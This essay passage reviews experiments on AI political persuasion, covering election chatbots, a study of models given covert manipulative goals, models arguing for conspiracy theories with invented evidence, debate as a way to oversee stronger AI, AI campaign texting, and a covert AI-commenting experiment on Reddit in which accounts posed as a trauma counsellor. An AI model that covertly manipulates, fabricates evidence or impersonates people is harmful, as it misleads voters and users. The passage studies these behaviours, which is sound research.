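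The study also couldn't measure whether people moved towards the right answer, since a statement such as "taxes should rise" has no right answer that a fact-checker can look up. The participants were paid to take a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense political conversations with an AI in ordinary life.

### Election chatbots in three countries

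In the same month, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). For the study, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

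In the United States, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares this with a realistic estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Higher support doesn't necessarily mean a changed vote, but Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with those who talked to the rival's.

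| Country | Candidate | Difference in the share who would vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences are larger than the effect of a single chatbot, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other side. In Canada, for example, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points among people who talked to a chatbot arguing for him. When the researchers told that chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, support rose by only 2.5 points. They found no clear difference between chatbots with and without this instruction in the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

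Among Americans whose preference changed, about a third of the change remained more than a month later. When Lin and colleagues compared everyone who had talked to one chatbot with everyone who had talked to the other, the remaining differences were of a similar size, but most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The follow-up was less likely to detect effects because fewer people had come back and the effects had shrunk.

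Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. If listeners could tell good evidence from bad, those chatbots should have been less persuasive. They were slightly less persuasive than their rivals in the United States and Poland and slightly more persuasive in Canada, with overlapping margins of error in every case. This suggests that inaccuracy reduced persuasion only a little, if at all, though the candidates differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect.

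Vargiu and Nai suspect that the gap in accuracy reflects an imbalance in what the models had learned. Some of the gap may also come from the grading. An AI graded these claims too, and in the supplementary material it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris for her openness, which it called too subjective to check. A passage praising Trump's integrity also got 0. A statement that Harris supports Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan, got 25 because she had since dropped the policy. A low grade could therefore mean a falsehood, an outdated fact or a one-sided opinion, and only the first two would mislead Alice about the facts.

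### Counting manipulative tactics

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Google DeepMind instead tested a model with a hidden aim, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements.

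The researchers divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first read cards with a one-sided selection of arguments. The second talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier fund, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. The third talked to a model that had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards the researchers checked whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

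The team looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. In the public policy discussions, at least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. An AI judge did the counting, and the team reported rates only for public policy because it had not validated the judge on the other topics.

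More than three times as many replies contained manipulative tactics, but on public policy the two models did not differ significantly in how many people they moved. Both did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to sign petitions. The results for the other topics were mixed:

- In finance, the model with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing preferences, but it was no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus.
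- In health, it reversed more preferences than the other model or the cards did. The model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between particular tactics and results. Participants were less likely to move toward the position the model was promoting when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or encouraged participants to doubt their environment.

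These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers compared several tactics with four outcomes and did not correct for the number of comparisons. At their 5 per cent significance threshold, about one comparison in twenty would appear significant by chance even if no tactic mattered. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Even a real correlation might have a different cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Similarly, if Bob mentioned his bakery only to neighbours who had already refused to help him, mentioning the bakery would correlate with refusal without causing it.

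The study suggests that counting an AI's manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure its danger. It also offers some support for prohibiting those tactics, since a persuader who gave them up might lose little. But the more restrained model still hid its aim and argued for one side, and on public policy it did about as well, so a ban on the eight tactics would have left most of that influence in place.

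The study provides little evidence about accuracy. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the policies had no agreed right answer, so nobody could show that a participant had moved away from the truth. To show that, researchers need topics where the facts mostly favour one side.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories come close, because most of the popular ones are false. Earlier experiments had found that a short conversation with an AI could lower belief in well-known theories that a lot of evidence contradicts. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still worked within days of an event, when little was known. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who suspected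 one behind the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

Some participants talked to an AI that tried to reduce their suspicion, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about an unrelated subject. Talking to the AI that tried to reduce suspicion lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk murder, compared with the unrelated conversation. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did.

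After the Trump shooting, the AI had very little evidence to offer because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Compared with conversations about older theories, it relied less on evidence and more on asking questions, recommending reliable sources and urging caution while so much was unknown. These methods of persuasion are hard to object to, but an AI that always urged caution would also talk people out of the occasional suspicion that later proved correct. The experiment couldn't test this because it included no true conspiracies.

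The effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first study, people who had talked to the AI about the shooting were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk study, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, but general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

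An experiment in which the AI always argues against false theories can't show whether truth gave it an advantage. In four studies reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. A fact-checking AI classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

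Three of the studies used GPT-4o, one with its safeguards removed, one in its standard form, and one with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The last study compared newer models from four companies and allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
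| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the other new model, mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince, and only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false.

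Truth gave a model no consistent advantage in persuading people unless the model had instructions to be accurate or declined to mislead. This is a serious problem for the hope that evidence works better for true conclusions. The AI could produce apparent evidence for either side, and participants thought the misleading version made stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial. It may have appealed to them partly because it agreed with something they already half suspected.

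Lying more also didn't clearly make a model more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more. The models differ in too many ways for this to be conclusive, but it fits Rand's view that lies have no special power to persuade. Lies aren't especially unpersuasive either, which makes it harder for listeners to spot them.

Truth did have an advantage in some of the other results. More people changed their minds by a large amount when the AI argued against their theory. In the study of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. That share rose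 by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, which could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, perhaps because a false post can damage their reputation. If so, they would pass on fewer of the falsehoods they come to believe, although the researchers measured only what people intended to post.

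The strongest support for public contest is that correcting the AI's false claims reversed their effect on belief. In the study without safeguards, participants who had heard the case for their theory learned that the AI had misled them, then talked to another AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant began 49 per cent confident in a theory about the government controlling people with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, reached 99 per cent after talking to standard GPT-4o, and dropped to 10 per cent after the correction.

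Outside an experiment, a correction rarely arrives within minutes or comes with an admission that the previous speaker lied. The rebuttal in the experiment also came last. The result does show that people who had just accepted a falsehood could still respond to a rebuttal.

### Debate in front of a judge

AI safety researchers want to know whether a reply from the other side helps even when both speakers know more than the listener. The general problem, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one. AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text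 conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), so a judge can't assume that a convincing speaker is right.

Debate experiments have one advantage over the political ones, because researchers can choose questions whose answers they know and count how often the judge gets them right. Judges may already know some answers, so in experiments from 2024, Kenton and colleagues also had judges answer without a debate, seeing only the question and the possible answers, to see what the debate added.

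In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged whether factual claims about the disease were true after hearing two AI systems debate them. The human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent. This setup is closer to Alice's situation than a logic puzzle would be, since she also has views about traffic before Bob speaks.

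*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a smaller but clearer improvement. Human judges gave the right answer 41.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 57.6 per cent after it. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the paper's own statistical test does not support its claim that the benefit carried over. Weaker AI judges did not improve. After the debate, the humans were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, which is a poor record if they are meant to supervise a system that might deceive them.

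*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports another experiment, with a more hopeful result for AI judges. The judges assessed a proposed answer after reading a critic's argument, and their verdicts were used as rewards for training a stronger model. This task differs from correcting one's own earlier opinion, so the two results don't contradict each other. The paper also describes 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system tries to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success. In all four games, that chance fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

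Sincerity may also matter. Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believed them, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, if a model's stated opinions count as beliefs. The experiment used subjective questions, so it can't show that the more persuasive side was more often right. A model that had learned something false could be most persuasive when arguing for it.

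Debate experiments thus give modest support to the view that having opposing sides argue helps, but their conditions are favourable. The researchers ensure that the right answer has an advocate as capable as its opponent, and nobody ensures this for Alice.

### What a rule about accuracy would catch

Someone who gave up on defining manipulation might settle for requiring AI systems to say only what is true. A fact-checker can apply that rule to Bob's message without knowing his motives or deciding whether he respects Alice's reason. The third conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues gives some idea of what this rule would achieve.

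Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15 per cent, in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

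When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction. It could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Belief in the theories still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of the study's conversations. We would expect this from the argument about Bob's four studies. Fact-checkers are limited in what they can do about such persuasion, since they would find nothing to flag.

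We can therefore separate accuracy from persuasiveness, at least claim by claim, even where nobody can say whether a message manipulates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became more accurate, and no less persuasive, after training on a selection of earlier conversations. A developer doesn't have to accept falsehoods to make a model persuasive, and a speaker with a good case has little to lose from the rule. The rule mainly burdens people who want to argue for something false, as most of us would want it to.

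Requiring an accurate conclusion is much harder than requiring accurate claims. GPT-5.2 came close when it declined to promote theories that were almost certainly false, but that works only where the developer or the model already has the right answer. A model that refused to argue for the wrong side on whether Alice's street should close would first have to decide which side was wrong. A rule about claims would at least make Bob's AI get the accident figures right, though someone else would still have to mention the speed bumps.

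## Whether stronger AI persuaders bring an advantage that others must match

Bob has good reason to mention the speed bumps, since they weaken Alice's case for closing the street. But mentioning them won't help him much if Alice has an AI that can talk to every household in town and he has only a stack of leaflets. He will probably want an AI of his own. Once he has one, Alice will want a better one, and neither will want to slow theirs down by approving every message before it goes out.

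People who fear a race between AI persuaders expect the same of parties, companies and governments. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A campaign can buy persuasive power and use it on as many people as it likes.
2. In a contest, what counts is how persuasive each side is compared with its rivals.
3. Listeners can't fully discount what a skilled persuader tells them, even when they know whose side it is on.
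4. A side that does without AI while its rival uses it will therefore lose votes, money or influence.
5. So each side has to adopt stronger systems and leave more of the persuading to them.

Suppose the town has 1,000 voters, evenly split, and an AI campaign wins over 20 of the other side's voters. If only Alice runs one, she wins by 520 votes to 480. If Bob runs one too, they are back at 500 each and both have paid for nothing. Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 20 more votes with the AI than without it, and the same is true of Bob, so both buy one although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Christiano described a similar situation, in which Alice and Bob each hurry to become cleverer because the other might. But this reasoning depends on the AI winning about 20 votes. If it wins none, or costs more than the votes are worth, Bob can keep using leaflets.

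### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence that AI gives its user an advantage comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the study of 76,977 British adults, ran the experiments with many of the same colleagues between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a conversation, as in the earlier study, but this time they talked to either an AI or a human, without being told which. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

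The human persuaders included "selected laypeople", who had come top in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

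| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching improved the debaters' results by only about one point, which could have been chance. That holds whether AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points or 6.0, the figure from a pooled analysis. AI led on all ten issues. In separate estimates of each human's persuasiveness, even the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

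People can agree with someone in a survey without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could raise money. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. They might have done better in person or by voice, which the experiment didn't test. Someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus also may not be willing to sign up for a monthly payment.

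### Where the advantage comes from

In the first experiment, a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the AI then had to keep to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

They think the number of claims explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. As we would expect if they are right, the restriction lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments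 were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

In these experiments, the AI beat world-champion debaters by saying more in the time available, not through special knowledge of human psychology. But the researchers shortened and slowed the messages together, so they can't say how much each change mattered. The chat platform also stopped the humans from pasting in text or starting to type while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaigner can keep a file of ready answers. And all the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the experiments don't show that an AI would persuade Bob's customers better than Bob, who has sold bread to half the town for years.

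If the advantage comes from volume, it is easy to match. Any ordinary chatbot can produce 300 words in a second, so Bob needs an AI much more than he needs a better one than Alice's. The gains from a stronger system look smaller. In the earlier British study, ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points, though different versions of one model differed by 3.5. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that some smaller models could compete with larger ones at persuasion, but the "voter" in that test was another AI, so the result is weak evidence about people. A race to adopt AI might therefore end quickly, once everyone has it. A race for the strongest system would continue as long as a few points could decide the result, and could intensify if later models had a more effective way to persuade than volume.

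The same finding gives campaigns a reason to delegate to AI. If Alice had to read and approve each 300-word reply, she would slow her AI to roughly human speed and might lose much of the benefit she bought it for. She could instead approve only its general instructions, but then she wouldn't know what it was telling her neighbours until afterwards.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, its participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it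 they gave.

A lead of 1.5 points after ten months is impressive for a 15-minute conversation, but a campaign that wanted the full effect would have to talk to people just before they voted, or keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations preserve the effect. Either way, rival campaigns would compete hardest for the same people's attention in the same few weeks.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

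For the American midterm elections of November 2026, several firms sold chatbots that hold text conversations with voters on a candidate's behalf. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person nearly always writes the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, one of the firms, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many.

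The firms do restrict their chatbots. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns supply speeches, press releases and policy documents for the AI to draw on instead of letting it use the open web. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second AI checks the first one's answers before they go out. But campaigns also rely on AI for some judgements. Convos's system scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the candidate), and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again.

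Most people who get these texts never answer. Vector told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7 per cent. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had Convos text more than 1.1 million people. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 of them replied, or about 0.9 per cent. These figures come from the firms and campaigns themselves, and they are hard to reconcile with a claim by Vector's Marty Santalucia, in KERA's report, that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, unless many of those responses never became conversations.

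In the election experiments, about one American in 25 switched to the chatbot's candidate when asked how they would vote that day, according to the study's senior author, David Rand, in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, Vector's chatbots would have won roughly 1,400 votes from 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 2,100 texts, spread over all the firm's clients. That estimate is probably too high, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support it and some who switched would have changed back before election day. Rand also warned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

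The figures published since the vote measure activity rather than effect, so they don't settle the matter. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, more than 90 per cent of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for the article thought the advertisements had made little difference, but that is only an impression, and those Republicans might have lost by more without them. We also can't learn much about conversations from video advertisements. Taylor's easy win in Wisconsin is no better as evidence that the texts worked, since she would almost certainly have won without them.

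A campaign could test whether its AI's texts work by not texting a random tenth of its list and comparing turnout and survey answers between the two groups. None of the figures the firms have released includes such a comparison.

### Why the effect may be small

Sceptics can first point out that the experiments paid people to sit through a conversation, while a campaign has to interrupt them to get their attention. *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a poll of 1,545 voters by the Center for Campaign Innovation, a Republican-aligned group. In the last week of the campaign, 53 per cent of respondents said they got three or more texts a day asking for money, so a chatbot's opening question had to compete with those messages.

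Older methods still reached far more people. In a *Q&A* (Greenwood, 2026), the general manager of NGP VAN, which sells canvassing software, discussed the company's count of 217.3 million doors knocked on by Democratic campaigns and progressive groups, and 42.8 million conversations with voters. Canvassers had a conversation at about one door in five, and more than a thousand times as many conversations as Vector's chatbots. Vector is a small part of a new industry, so the gap will narrow. But if an AI is twice as persuasive as a canvasser and a fiftieth as likely to get an answer, a campaign with plenty of volunteers should send them to knock on doors.

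The comparison changes when money is the limit. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) simulated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting them to talk to the AI. The cost was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The paper concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. That may be right, but campaigns would still have a reason to use a method that costs a quarter to a half less per persuaded voter.

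It is also unclear whether conversation adds anything. Hackenburg's team cites 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of message or audience. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which AI persuaded people to moderate their political views, but long conversations and customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. If that held generally, Bob's leaflet would need only one good paragraph. The finding is hard to reconcile with AI's large lead in the 2026 experiments, where longer messages with more claims did much better. The kind of opinion tested may explain the difference, since people may know less about a policy proposal than about their own political identity.

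Changing minds may not be the best way to win. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that its effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. Information-heavy conversations, which change opinions most, were less effective at producing political action. A campaign that only needs its supporters to turn up might gain little from an AI that argues well.

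People also have a crude defence against AI persuaders, which is not to reply. About 99 in every 100 people who got a text from Vector's chatbots never entered into a conversation. But in the 2026 experiments, people who did listen couldn't selectively discount what they heard. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost nothing to do with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This supports the claim that people can't correct for a skilled persuader once they are listening.

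### What cancellation would look like

The sceptics' remaining argument is that rival campaigns cancel each other out, since neither side can gain much when both put in nearly equal effort. The Center for Campaign Innovation's poll fits this fairly well. Voters heard more from Democrats than from Republicans in all 12 kinds of contact it covered, from phone calls to requests from friends, but in most of them the gap was only two or three percentage points.

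This is a good reason to doubt that AI will swing many elections, but it doesn't count against the race. In the town of 1,000 voters, Alice and Bob both bought an AI and the vote stayed at 500 each. Someone comparing the results before and after would conclude that the AIs had no effect, but Bob would have lost if only Alice had used one. The effects cancel out when both sides keep up, so the useful evidence would come from elections where only one side used AI.

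The 2026 midterms are only a weak test of whether stronger AI persuaders bring an advantage. KERA reported that Republicans had adapted to AI faster than Democrats. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, relaying the New York Times, suggested that Democratic hesitation might give Republicans an edge in tight races. Democrats did well, so any edge was too small to stand out. But Democrats had used AI too, since Vector, Parsi and the Wisconsin group were all on their side, and an unpopular governing party can lose for many other reasons.

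Equally strong persuaders also cancel out more in some contests than in others. A vote for Alice's side is a vote Bob's side doesn't get. Charities compete for donors too, but when the AI persuaded people to give to Save the Children, the money came from bonuses they could have kept. Two charities with equally good AIs might therefore both raise more, at the donors' expense. A third charity that didn't use AI might lose nothing, or it might lose donations because its usual donors had already given to the other two.

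Using AI can put people off, which the simple model leaves out. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that when people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them, trying to persuade them and using AI each drew a more negative reaction. Progressive groups told the New York Times that they received angry emails about their use of AI. A voter in Dallas told NPR that an AI advertisement shows him a campaign doesn't care about what it is making. If enough people feel this way, a side could gain by not using AI and saying so publicly.

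Campaigns may still race to adopt AI, because they act on what they believe about it. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the professionals surveyed thought AI would be essential for competing within an election cycle or two, though only 68 people answered. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a separate survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 83 per cent of strategists and consultants said they used AI regularly. Much of this use is drafting emails and sorting data, so the figure is weak evidence about persuasion. Still, a manager who isn't sure whether AI texting works has to weigh its modest price against the risk of losing narrowly to an opponent who paid for it.

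Parsi's campaign shows that people don't always adopt AI for that reason. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and said the decision was probably the most complicated of his campaign. He said he was persuaded because the chatbot could help voters feel that someone was listening. He also phoned many of the people it had marked as strongly opposed to him, though most campaigns would do the opposite. This suggests that a candidate can let a chatbot handle the texting and still make the decisions.

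### Close contests and unequal access

A small effect can decide a close election. The 1,400 votes in the generous calculation above would not have changed the result of most American elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Campaigns can't be sure beforehand which contests will be that close, so each has some reason to buy whatever might move a few hundred votes, even though most will waste their money.

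Hackenburg's team warns that power could go to whoever can most readily obtain and use the best AI systems, which may be the companies, campaigns and governments that already have the most resources. But if skilled persuasion becomes cheap, small charities and local activists can afford it for the first time. Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran for Congress in California and lost, had three staff members use AI to replace nearly all the software his campaign would have paid for. This gave him an organisation he might not otherwise have been able to afford.

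Cheap AI persuasion wouldn't make the contest equal, because campaigns still have to reach people. Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan paid $170,000 for its AI texting platform, which is more than most local activists can afford. Before AI, a poor campaign might have had a brilliant speaker, an advantage that a rich campaign couldn't easily buy. If everyone in Alice's town has an equally good AI, neither side is more skilled at persuasion, so the side that can pay to reach more people wins more of them over.

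Even if both sides had equal access to a model, its developer could still favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Most people would be glad that GPT-5.2 declined to promote conspiracy theories. But a developer that can train a model to refuse such requests can also train it to argue less persuasively for a proposed tax, and a campaign that relied on the model might not notice.

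### Chatbots that face no rival

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but the owner of a popular chatbot already has users. About half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, and about a quarter used them daily, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information.

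NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He started the conversation himself, and nobody was arguing for the other candidate. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep their answers politically neutral. But AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources, so outsiders can't easily tell what biases might shape an answer. Some owners don't aim for neutrality. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) gives Elon Musk's Grok as an example of a chatbot explicitly meant to reflect its owner's views.

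The owner of a widely used chatbot could move many votes by slightly tilting its answers. If a campaign texted all 4 million voters in a state, got conversations with 1.2 per cent of them and won over one in 25 of those, it would gain about 1,900 votes. If 15 per cent of the same voters asked a chatbot about the election and a tilt in its answers changed one vote in a hundred, the owner would move 6,000 votes, despite being only a quarter as persuasive in each conversation. This assumes that everyone used the same chatbot. If three companies shared the users equally, each could move about 2,000 votes, and some of the effect would cancel if they leaned in different directions.

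Campaigns compete to influence what these chatbots tell people, but they don't control the chatbots themselves. They design their websites for AI systems to read and add details to their candidates' online profiles. VisionHeight, a cybersecurity firm, also found dozens of fake local newspapers apparently meant to trick chatbots into favourable coverage. A rival can respond by publishing its own pages, but it can't so easily counter the chatbot company's decisions about how much weight to give each page.

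The race argument doesn't fit this case very well. Bob can match Alice's AI by buying one, but neither of them can match a company that half the town consults every week. Johnson could have asked a second chatbot or a neighbour the same questions, but he would have needed a reason to. A voter has more reason to be careful with a text message that names its candidate than with a helpful answer to his own question.

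## Whether labels and warnings protect the listener

A law could make a chatbot give its users the kind of notice that a campaign's text gives a voter, but legislators would have to decide what the notice should say. Suppose Bob's AI sends Alice the four studies that support keeping the street open and leaves out the six that don't. The law could make it tell her any of these things:

- An AI wrote the message. Alice then knows that the author has never lived on the street and could write to every household at once.
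- The bakery paid for it. Alice can guess what the sender wants.
- Its purpose is to make her vote against the closure. Alice no longer has to guess, and can read the message as one side's case.
- It leaves out six studies. Alice can ask for them.

Alice most needs to know whether the sender chose those four studies fairly. Knowing that an AI wrote the message barely helps, because the honest town planner might use an AI too. Knowing the sender's purpose helps more, and knowing about the omission answers the question.

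A disclosure protects a listener if it makes them resist misleading messages more than honest ones. Most experiments measure only whether people become harder to persuade, so a disclosure that made people resist both equally would look like a success.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView told members that some of the accounts arguing with them belonged to an AI. Researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months without disclosing that an AI wrote them, which broke the forum's rules. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In a draft, the researchers said their comments had changed minds several times as often as human ones. After an outcry they decided not to publish, so the claim never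 went through peer review.

A label would have done some good there. People give weight to a counsellor's account of her patients because she was in the room, and a reader who learned that there was no counsellor would have little reason to still believe the account. But the label wouldn't give that reader any reason to reject an argument about the minimum wage, because the argument's merits don't depend on who made it.

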